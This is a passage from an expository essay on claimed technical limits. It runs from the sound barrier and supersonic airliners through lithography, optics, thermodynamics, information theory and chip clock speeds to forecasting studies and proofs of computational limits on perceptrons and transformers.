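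At Mach 1.2 with 45 degrees of sweep, Mₙ is 1.2 × 0.707, or about 0.85. The aircraft is supersonic, but its wing behaves much like a straight wing flying below the speed of sound. The table shows how the effect grows with the angle and how sweep worsens performance at low speed.

| Sweep angle | Mₙ when the aircraft is at Mach 1.2 | Aircraft speed at which Mₙ reaches 0.8 | Lift at a given low speed, relative to a straight wing |
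|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.20 | Mach 0.80 | 100% |
| 35° | 0.98 | Mach 0.98 | 67% |
| 45° | 0.85 | Mach 1.13 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.60 | Mach 1.60 | 25% |

The last column follows from the same idea. Lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so if only the crosswise part of the flow produces lift, lift falls with the square of cos Λ. A swept-wing aircraft therefore has to land faster or carry a larger wing. Real wings also gain less than the formula predicts, because the flow is more complicated at the tips and where the wing meets the fuselage.

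Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist, presented the idea in 1935, at the same conference in Rome where Jacobs showed his photographs of shock waves. His paper dealt with wings at supersonic speeds, which no engine of the time could reach, and most of the audience took little notice. German researchers kept working on the idea, but American researchers forgot it, including some who had been in the room.

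Robert T. Jones, a largely self-taught engineer at Langley, independently reached the same result early in 1945. While studying narrow triangular wings, he noticed that his equations for their lift did not contain the Mach number. He explained that if a wing's leading edge is swept back far enough, the component of the airflow perpendicular to that edge is subsonic even when the aircraft is supersonic. The required sweep is about 34 degrees at Mach 1.2 and 60 degrees at Mach 2.

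Theodorsen, who had once dismissed photographs of shock waves as an optical illusion, reviewed Jones's paper and rejected it. He thought Jones was relying on intuition, and he wanted a proper mathematical derivation. Langley held back the report while its engineers tested swept wings, and they found that sweep cut drag by a factor of almost four. In May 1945, before the results were widely known, an American team reached Busemann's laboratory in Germany and found years of wind-tunnel data supporting the same conclusion. George Schairer, a Boeing engineer on the team, wrote home about the data, and Boeing gave its new B-47 bomber wings swept back 35 degrees.

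The ten-year delay is relevant to later claims of a limit because a survey of expert opinion in 1936 would have missed one of the main ways to raise the limit on aircraft speed. Langley's staff told Becker that year that aircraft would probably get no faster than 550 mph. The method was already in print, and Busemann had described it to leading specialists, including Langley's own representative.

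### The area rule and the F-102

Sweep reduces the drag of a wing, but engineers also had to reduce the drag of the whole aircraft. After Langley fitted slots to its large wind tunnels around 1950, its engineer Richard Whitcomb could measure complete models near Mach 1. He found that a wing and fuselage together had far more drag than the sum of their separate drags.

Near Mach 1, a disturbance in the air spreads a long way sideways and weakens very slowly. Far from the aircraft, the airflow therefore depends on the total area of each slice through the aircraft, and it hardly matters how much of that area is wing or fuselage. Whitcomb concluded that the drag rise depends mainly on how this cross-sectional area changes from nose to tail, a principle that became known as the area rule. The drag rise is small if the area changes smoothly, but a sudden increase, such as where the wings begin,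 produces strong shock waves.

The remedy was to narrow the fuselage where the wings join it, so that the total cross-sectional area changes gradually along the aircraft. In Whitcomb's tests, removing as much cross-section from the fuselage as the wings added cut the extra drag rise by more than half on some models and almost eliminated it on others.

A formula for an ideally smooth, slender body shows how much shape matters. Its wave drag, which is the part of the drag caused by shock waves, is at least

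D = q × (9π/2) × (A/L)²

where A is the largest cross-section, L is the length, and q is half the air density times the speed squared. Reducing the largest cross-section by 20 percent lowers this minimum by 36 percent. Making the body 20 percent longer lowers it by about 31 percent. A real aircraft with a bumpy area curve has much more wave drag than the minimum, so smoothing the curve can save even more.

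The Air Force ordered a supersonic jet interceptor from the American manufacturer Convair, which designed the F-102, an aircraft with thin triangular wings. Tests at Langley in 1952 indicated that it would not be supersonic. Whitcomb explained why to Convair's engineers, but the company had already committed to building the first prototypes. They flew in 1953 and early 1954 and could reach only about Mach 0.98 in level flight.

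Convair then lengthened the fuselage by 11 feet, narrowed it at the middle and added bulges near the tail to smooth the area curve. The reshaped aircraft first flew in December 1954. It passed Mach 1 while still climbing and later reached Mach 1.22. Convair had also reduced the weight and fitted a more powerful version of the engine, so the new shape does not explain all of the improvement.

The sound barrier was still a real obstacle for designers seven years after Yeager's flight. The F-102 had a jet engine and a thin wing, and the large company that built it knew supersonic flight was possible, but the aircraft could not fly faster than sound.

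### What it costs to carry passengers

Thin wings, sweep and the area rule reduce wave drag but do not eliminate it. Any aircraft that flies faster than sound has to keep supplying energy to its shock waves, which subsonic aircraft mostly avoid. The effect on fuel is easiest to see through the lift-to-drag ratio, the number of kilograms an aircraft can hold up for each kilogram of drag. In steady level flight,

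fuel burned per kilometre = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency × energy in each kilogram of fuel)

Concorde, the British-French airliner, had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7 at its cruising speed of Mach 2, compared with about 17 for the Boeing 747 at Mach 0.85. The table shows the formula's results for both aircraft, using round figures for an Atlantic crossing and 43 megajoules per kilogram of fuel.

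| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight midway through the flight | 135 tonnes | 280 tonnes |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Engine efficiency | 40% | 35% |
| Fuel per kilometre | 11 kg | 11 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 400 |
| Fuel per seat over 5,800 km | about 640 kg | about 160 kg |

Concorde burned as much fuel per kilometre as an aircraft twice its weight, and four times as much per seat. Its engines were more efficient at cruising speed than the heavier aircraft's, so the difference came from drag and from how few people it could carry. These estimates leave out take-off and acceleration through Mach 1, when Concorde burned extra fuel in its exhaust for more thrust.

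Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. Too few people were willing to pay for that speed to support an industry. Airlines had taken options on dozens of Concordes in the 1960s, but only British Airways and Air France flew them, with 14 aircraft between them. The British and French governments paid for the development and never recovered the money. Service began in 1976 and ended in 2003, three years after a fatal crash near Paris. The Soviet Union's rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

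Boeing tested the market again in 2001 with the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner designed to fly just below Mach 1. Airlines preferred to save fuel, and in 2002 Boeing dropped the project and began work on the aircraft that became the 787. The 787 and the Airbus A350 cruise at about Mach 0.85, and smaller airliners at about Mach 0.78.

### The sonic boom and the law

Supersonic flight also disturbs people on the ground. Each part of an aircraft that disrupts the airflow makes its own shock wave. As these waves travel to the ground, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a loud double bang. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

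In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the country without special permission. This closed most of the routes on which Concorde might have made money. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that the agency objected to sonic booms rather than to speed itself, but it limited speed because researchers had been unable to settle on an acceptable level of boom. The agency noted at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

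Supersonic aircraft can use differences in air temperature to keep their sonic boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the shock waves turn back before they reach the ground. With sound travelling at 343 metres per second at the ground and 295 at cruising altitude, the limit in still air is 343/295, or about Mach 1.16.

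Boom Supersonic, an American company, demonstrated the effect in January 2025 with the XB-1, a small piloted test aircraft. The XB-1 reached Mach 1.12, and the company's microphones on the ground picked up no boom. Boom retired the aircraft after one more supersonic flight the following month. The company plans an airliner called Overture, which would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 over the sea but have to slow down over land.

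NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter. Its X-59 has a nose that takes up nearly a third of its length and an engine on top of the fuselage. According to Daleo's *X-59 Officially Changes Hands From Lockheed to NASA* (2026), these features are meant to keep the shock waves from merging. The aircraft first went supersonic on 5 June 2026, at Mach 1.1 (NASA, 2026). "I didn't feel anything," said the pilot, Jim Less. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude NASA designed it for, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026).

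In an update after the 25th flight, NASA (2026) wrote that the X-59's handling, stability and structural loads closely matched its simulations. In 1946, Langley's specialists could not explain why their test methods gave conflicting results for complete aircraft. But NASA had not yet measured whether the X-59 is quiet, because booms from a chase plane drowned out any sound it made. D'Urso (2026) reported in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review* that NASA took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November 2026. The sound measurements were still to come. After them, NASA plans to fly the X-59 over several American communities and ask people what they heard.

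The law may change before those answers are available. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban, and on 2 July 2026 the agency published a proposal to replace it with a noise limit. Under the proposal, operators could fly at any speed if the boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about one part in 19,000 of normal air pressure, and roughly a twentieth of the pressure rise from Concorde's boom.

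According to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and the president's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to lift the ban, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The firm doubts that allowing supersonic flight only where no boom reaches the ground will be enough to revive the industry.

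The likely time savings support that doubt. Cruising at Mach 1.15 instead of 0.85 would save a little over an hour on a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States, but it would keep the aircraft close to the speed at which its drag coefficient is highest. A quieter design such as the X-59 might eventually allow higher speeds over land under a looser noise limit, but it would not reduce fuel use.

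Yeager's flight overturned the claim that no aircraft could pass the speed of sound, and thousands of military aircraft have since done so. Later optimistic forecasts were also wrong. In the 1960s, American planners expected airlines to be flying about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but the actual number was 14. Neither Concorde nor the Sonic Cruiser overcame the cost limit on passenger flight, which has held so far, though a cheaper design could still end it. Langley's 550 mph was wrong as a limit on aircraft, but long-haul passengers today fly at very close to that speed.

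## Other predicted technical limits, including those that held

This section compares the sound barrier with seven other predicted limits from aviation, chip-making, microscopy, physics and communications, including some that nobody has passed. The cases are hand-picked, so the share that failed cannot be used to estimate how often such predictions fail in general. Each case shows what the claim assumed and whether that assumption held.

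### Jet engines in 1923

In the early 1920s the US Army asked the Bureau of Standards whether a jet could replace the propeller. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist there, analysed the most obvious design. A piston engine would drive a piston compressor, fuel would burn continuously in the compressed air, and the hot gas would leave through a nozzle at about a mile per second.

Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, compared the fuel that a jet and a propeller would need for the same useful power. He assumed that a propeller turned 70 percent of its engine's power into useful work. His fuel rates give these ratios:

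| Flying speed (mph) | Fuel for the jet, relative to a propeller |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 times |
| 200 | 5.2 times |
| 250 | 4.2 times |
| 300 | 3.6 times |
| 350 | 3.1 times |

A propeller pushes a large mass of air backwards slowly, while this jet pushed a small mass very fast. Thrust grows with the speed of the stream, but the stream's energy grows with the square of that speed, so the jet left most of its energy behind in the air. The jet compares better at higher flight speeds because useful power is thrust times flight speed, and a fast jet loses little thrust as the aircraft speeds up.

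The highest speed foreseen at the time was about 250 mph. Up to roughly that speed, the compressor alone would need a more powerful engine than a propeller would, and Buckingham expected the engine and compressor together to weigh at least 50% more per horsepower. He saw no prospect that a jet of this sort "will ever be of practical value, even for military purposes".

In February 1939, Jacobs's group at Langley began to repeat the calculation for speeds near 500 mph. Extending Buckingham's formula to that speed cuts the jet's disadvantage to about 2.3 times, even if the propeller is still 70 percent efficient. Ellis and Brown, in *NACA Investigation of a Jet-Propulsion System Applicable to Flight*, wrote that a fair comparison at 570 mph was impossible because nobody could build a propeller aircraft that fast. The group also found that compressing the air more barely changed overall efficiency,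 because it extracted more energy from the fuel but wasted almost as much by making the jet faster. A light blower could therefore replace Buckingham's heavy compressor.

Even so, the group passed over the turbojet, the design that succeeded. In a turbojet, a turbine in the hot exhaust drives the compressor, so it needs no piston engine. Langley considered a gas turbine but rejected it as too experimental, and built its test rig around an 825-horsepower piston engine. A German turbojet aircraft flew in August 1939 and a British one in May 1941. Langley stopped its experiments in April 1943. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, blames the NACA's strategy of getting the most from existing technology, along with its committee structure.

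Buckingham had dismissed turbine-driven compressors because they could not compress the air enough. But in his own table, lowering the compression ratio from 10 to 3 raised fuel use by only about 20 percent, and the first turbojets had ratios of 3 or 4.

His arithmetic was right for the design and speeds he named, and engineers avoided the limit by changing both. His reasoning still applies to modern airliner engines, in which a large fan pushes most of the air around the hot core at moderate speed, wasting less energy. But near the end of his report he also predicted that other ways of producing the jet would face the same "insuperable" obstacle, a broader claim that the turbojet disproved.

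### Printing chips with light

Chip-makers spent decades expecting light to become too coarse for printing circuits. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced these forecasts through trade journals, company records and interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry. The forecasts rested on a standard formula from optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

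NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. k₁ accounts for the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive coating on the chip.

Around 1978, industry experts thought NA could not usefully exceed about 0.167. A wider lens prints finer lines but keeps them sharp over a smaller depth, and the surface of a chip is never perfectly flat. The depth of focus is

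depth = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Manufacturers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives 0.5/NA, so NA could be at most 0.167 at any wavelength. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was about 240 nanometres, which put the smallest feature at 1.44 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before 1990.

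| Conditions | Wavelength (nm) | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Limit predicted around 1978 | 240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Depth of focus equal to the feature | 240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| The same, with the best laboratory process | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The optics in the formula was correct, but the experts had treated the current state of the industry as fixed when they applied it. The leading machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which are hard to build with a larger NA. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and in the 1980s the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon made lenses that would have seemed out of reach five years earlier. Semiconductor manufacturers also learned to control their process closely enough to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature.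 Better coatings and tighter control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

Developers designed the first X-ray printing machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 any replacement for optical printing had to reach about 0.1 micrometres. X-ray masks were also harder to make accurately, because they had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray printing.

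Manufacturers passed both the predicted limit of 1.44 micrometres and the one that replaced it. When Henderson wrote, experts put the limit at about 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to stop being the dominant method within three or four years. Manufacturers went below 0.2 micrometres around 2000, still using light, and later went much smaller with the mask techniques that Markov describes. They did not begin mass production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, until around 2019.

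Henderson also considers what would have happened if X-rays had arrived on time. Historians could then have explained the end date simply by the wavelength of light, and nobody would have discovered how much the forecast depended on lenses and factory practice.

### Abbe's limit on microscopes

Microscopes are subject to the same optics. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the finest repeating pattern that a light microscope can show. Closely spaced lines scatter light at wide angles, and the lens must catch some of that scattered light to form an image of them. If the lines are too close together, the light misses the lens and the pattern disappears. The smallest spacing is

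d = wavelength / (2 × NA)

For green light of 500 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 180 nanometres. That is fine enough to see a bacterium but not the proteins inside it, which are a few nanometres across.

In the 1930s, electron microscopes showed details smaller than this size by using electrons, which have a much shorter wavelength than light. But they usually need dead samples in a vacuum, so biologists still wanted to use light to see fine detail in living cells.

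The German-based physicist Stefan Hell proposed one in 1994 and demonstrated it by 2000. A laser makes fluorescent molecules in the sample glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches off all of them except those near the centre of the ring. Both beams are as blurred as Abbe's formula requires, but the region that still glows can be much smaller. Its width is about

d / √(1 + I/Iₛ)

where I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and Iₛ is the intensity needed to switch off about half the molecules. A beam 99 times as intense as Iₛ makes the region ten times smaller, or about 18 nanometres.

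Another method, which several American groups demonstrated in 2006, makes only a few scattered molecules glow at a time. Each appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can find the centre of a lone blur very accurately. The error is roughly the blur's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photons, so with 400 photons, a standard deviation of 100 nanometres gives an error of about 5 nanometres. After thousands of images, the computer plots all the centres on one map.

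Hell and two American researchers, Eric Betzig and William Moerner, shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Abbe's argument depends on the whole sample being visible at once, and their methods bypass his limit by controlling which molecules glow and when. The lenses focus light no more sharply than before. However, researchers normally have to attach fluorescent labels to whatever they want to see, and the strong light can harm living cells.

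### Light, heat engines and noisy channels

The speed of light has the same kind of formula behind it as the supposed wall at the speed of sound. In Einstein's theory of relativity, the energy of a moving object is its energy at rest multiplied by

1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. This becomes infinite at v = c, as the Prandtl-Glauert factor does at Mach 1. No finite amount of energy can therefore bring an object with mass up to the speed of light.

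The two limits differ in how well their formulas match measurements near the speed at which each formula gives infinity. Wind-tunnel measurements departed from the airflow formula well below Mach 1, but relativity keeps matching measurements. In 1964 William Bertozzi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology timed electrons with enough energy to reach 7.7 times the speed of light under Newton's mechanics, and found them moving at the speed of light to within his measurement error. By 2000 the CERN laboratory near Geneva was giving electrons about 200,000 times their energy at rest, and they were still about 4 millimetres per second slower than light.

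Physicists have taken apparent exceptions to the light-speed limit seriously. In 2011 a team in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles with very little mass, had arrived from CERN 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team later traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical fibre.

Engineers can still avoid some practical effects of the speed-of-light limit. A signal needs at least 57 milliseconds to travel the 17,000 kilometres from London to Sydney, so internet companies keep copies of popular files in both cities.

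The limit on heat engines is older. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Suppose someone built a better engine. It could drive a perfect Carnot engine in reverse, as a heat pump, and the pair would move heat from a cold place to a hot one with no outside supply of work. Nobody has ever observed that, and the second law of thermodynamics rules it out.

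Under Carnot's limit, an engine that uses steam at 100 degrees Celsius and is cooled at 20 degrees can turn at most 21 percent of its heat into work. James Watt's engines of the late eighteenth century turned about 3 percent. The best gas-fired power stations now reach about 64 percent, three times the limit for Watt's steam, but they burn gas at around 1,600 degrees, where the limit is 84 percent. Engineers have improved engines over two centuries by raising the temperature of the heat source and reducing waste, but no engine has passed Carnot's limit. A fuel cell avoids the limit because it turns chemical energy directly into electricity, without first making heat.

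Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, derived a comparable limit for communication in 1948. A channel with bandwidth B (the range of frequencies it carries), signal power S and noise power N can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second with as few errors as the user likes. Above that rate, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare. A telephone line that carries about 3,100 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 31,000 bits per second. Modems sent 300 bits per second in the early 1960s and 33,600 by 1996, on lines a little cleaner than this example.

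Shannon proved that codes close to the limit exist but did not show how to build practical ones. Many engineers came to treat a lower rate as the real ceiling, because the decoding methods of the 1960s became unworkably slow there. In 1993 French researchers presented turbo codes, which beat that ceiling and needed only about 12 percent more signal power than the theoretical minimum. By 2001 other codes had come within about 1 percent of the minimum in simulations. These codes overturned the ceiling that engineers had inferred from their own methods, but Shannon's theorem held.

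Home internet connections later ran hundreds of times faster over the same telephone wires by using a much wider range of frequencies than a voice call. This raised B, the bandwidth in Shannon's formula, so the formula still applied.

### The end of faster clocks

For about thirty years, chip-makers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the number of switches per second. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4, the capacitance falls by the same factor and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power halves. Since twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

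The rule depends on lowering the voltage, and around 2005 that became impractical. A transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off. At room temperature, the leakage of a conventional transistor grows roughly tenfold for every 70 to 100 millivolts cut from its switching threshold. Dennard's paper had noted that this relationship would not scale with the transistor's dimensions. With the voltage stuck near one volt, a further 1.4-fold shrink at rising clock speeds would double the heat per square millimetre.

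Clock speeds stalled as a result. Intel's processors had gone from 33 megahertz around 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a rise of more than a hundredfold, but twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz.

The limit has held for that design, a conventional silicon transistor that gets faster as it shrinks. Computers have improved in other ways, mainly by doing many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, runs at less than 2 gigahertz. It can still do more than 4,000 times as many basic arithmetic operations per second as Intel's 2004 processor, using about six times the power.

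Running work in parallel helps only if the task can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, even unlimited processors can make it at most ten times faster. A prediction in 2004 that clock speeds would soon stop rising would have been nearly right, but computers kept improving.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Several researchers have checked forecasts in bulk, which avoids picking famous cases by their outcome. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins's team collected forecasts looking ten or more years ahead from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 percent) came true on time. The team counted a forecast as on time if its error was within 30 percent of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast could be six years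 early or late. The team calculated that random guesses would have succeeded 21 percent of the time.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher score. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts about the year 2020, drawn from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and the average was 0.76 out of 1. This test was easier to pass because a technology only had to exist somewhere by 2020 as a tested, commercially available or experimentally deployed system, and the graders could give partial credit.

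Measured forecast accuracy depends on both the field and the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti's forecasts scored 0.87 for sensing, communication and other information technology but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar gap among 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its steady trends were already visible in 1967.

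These studies provide almost no evidence about claims of impossibility. Mullins's data contained no forecasts that something would fail to happen by a given date. Kott and Perconti's list had a few, such as a prediction that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, but they did not report a separate score for them. Such a prediction also claims only that something will not happen yet, not that it is impossible. Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 exercise on mental health care in which half of the 18 predictions were that something would not occur. Thirteen of the 18 proved right, but that total includes both positive and negative predictions, and mental health care has little to do with engineering.

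*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to testing whether pessimists about technology are usually wrong. Fewer than half of the American predictions Wise examined had come true or were in the process of doing so, and specialists did no better in their own field than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, which counts against a general rule that pessimists are usually wrong. But predicting no change is different from claiming that change is impossible. For example, someone can expect propeller aircraft to remain in use without believing that jets are impossible.

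Other studies counted the technologies that forecasters missed. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at the "breakthrough technologies" named by MIT's magazine Technology Review. Only four had reached annual sales above $10 billion, compared with eight technologies the magazine had not picked. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, report on experts who made 17 predictions in 2001 about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. A later panel judged 15 of the predictions close to correct or right in direction, but none of the experts had predicted three breakthroughs that had since arrived. Leaving a technology off a list is weaker than calling it impossible, so these misses don't count as failed limit claims either.

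Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concluded that little can be learned from such exercises. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that most old forecasts are vague, seldom include a degree of confidence and vary greatly in difficulty. One from 1964 was for "reliable" weather forecasts, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. He is also unconvinced by the random-guess comparison in Mullins's study.

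### Why failed limits are easier to remember

Muehlhauser noticed that people who argue about long-range forecasting mostly trade anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that came true and doubters listing ones that failed. Arguments about technical limits have the same weakness, and the available anecdotes also favor one side.

Suppose engineers make 100 claims about technical limits and 10 turn out to be wrong. A wrong claim makes a good story, with a confident expert and a later triumph, so writers retell 8 of the 10. A correct claim usually ends with nothing happening, so they retell only 2 of the 90. A reader who sees only these ten stories might infer that 80 percent of limit claims are wrong, when the true rate is 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in how often writers retell the two kinds of story will distort the apparent rate.

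Many correct claims of a limit also stop people from making the attempts whose failure would have made the claims memorable. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences said it would stop examining proposals for perpetual-motion machines and solutions to three ancient geometry problems (squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle). Mathematicians did not prove the geometry problems impossible with a straightedge and compass until 1837 and 1882, and no perpetual-motion machine has ever worked. All four judgements held, yet they seldom appear in collections of expert predictions. Four cases are too few to estimate how often such claims hold, but the Academy chose them before anyone knew the outcomes.

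Wrong claims can also escape notice if people believe them and stop trying. Buckingham's verdict might have stood for years longer if the NACA had been the only group working on jets, since its Langley laboratory kept the piston engine even after redoing his calculation. Henderson describes a similar risk inside companies, where the belief that a technology has reached its limit sends money to rival technologies and can make the forecast come true. Untested errors make limit claims look more reliable than they are, but forgetting the correct claims has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from anecdotes which effect is larger.

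A fair estimate would start with a complete set of limit claims, such as every one printed in one engineering journal over ten years. Researchers would record each claim's exact wording and conditions before checking whether it held, then count how many claims anyone had seriously tried to overturn. None of the forecast studies described here did this.

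## Mathematical proofs of limits on AI systems

People often draw a much wider claim about AI from a theorem than its proof supports. The main theorems in this section have held, while most of the wider claims have failed or remain unsettled.

### The XOR proof in *Perceptrons*

A perceptron is an early neural network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. The simplest version multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what such machines cannot do in their book *Perceptrons* (1969).

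The best-known example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition makes θ zero or more, so 2θ ≥ θ and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. But the fourth condition requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so no weights satisfy all four conditions, however long the perceptron trains.

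Three units in two layers can compute XOR for two binary inputs. The first unit outputs 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and the second outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is more than 0.5.

Rosenblatt's full machines already had a fixed layer of feature detectors in front of the adjustable weights, so Minsky and Papert asked how many inputs a single detector must depend on. For parity, the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, they proved that at least one detector must depend on every input. Averaging a working perceptron's weighted sum over every reordering of its n inputs gives a polynomial in the number of 1s, and its degree is at most the number of inputs to the largest detector. The polynomial must cross the threshold each time the number of 1s rises by one, so it crosses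 n times and its degree must be at least n.

Minsky and Papert knew that deeper networks could compute XOR, but they doubted that such networks could be trained dependably, because nobody had a learning rule for several adjustable layers that was as dependable as the perceptron's rule for one. Their intuitive judgement was that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and they asked other researchers to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams rejected it by training networks with a hidden layer on XOR and parity. They used backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Later work overturned the conjecture about deeper networks, though the theorem about single layers still holds.

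### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, using the results of the layer below, and the number of layers is the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem about circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, much as a perceptron does. They considered transformers that store each number with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. They proved that anything such a transformer does in one pass can also be done by threshold circuits of constant depth, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, which includes counting, sorting, multiplication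 and division.

Tasks in which each step depends on the previous one seem to need more rounds of computation as the input grows. For example, a regular twelve-sided solid can sit in 60 orientations that look identical apart from markings on its faces, and the task is to find its final orientation after a list of n rotations. A person can apply the rotations in order, and a circuit can combine them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, in about log₂ n rounds. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds however long the list is.

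Merrill and Sabharwal listed other tasks that such a transformer cannot solve exactly if standard conjectures are true, including systems of linear equations and general planning problems. They speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, which suggested "a potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". They also stated two conditions that turned out to be very important: the limits apply only to long enough inputs, and the proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

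These limits may apply only to very long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with d layers can decide whether a path connects two points in any network of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. That is about 1,000 points with 40 layers, a million with 60, and a billion with 80, far more than current models can take in at once. But this result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

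He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how well small transformers learn the rotation problem through training. They showed the models the correct orientation after every rotation. Without writing any intermediate text, a model with 2 layers kept track for about 8 rotations, one with 4 layers for about 30, and one with 8 layers for about 110. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadrupled the number of rotations a model could track, but each model failed on longer lists.

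### How many steps a chain of thought needs

When a model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass through all its layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that T intermediate tokens raise the number of sequential steps a transformer can do from its fixed depth to T. The limit on a single pass still holds, but the model can make many passes before it answers.

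How much chain of thought helps depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that adding steps in proportion to the logarithm of the input length helps only a little. Steps in proportion to the input length itself are enough for every task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including the rotation problem. In general, a transformer can do the work of a t-step computer program (formally, a Turing machine) with about t steps of chain of thought.

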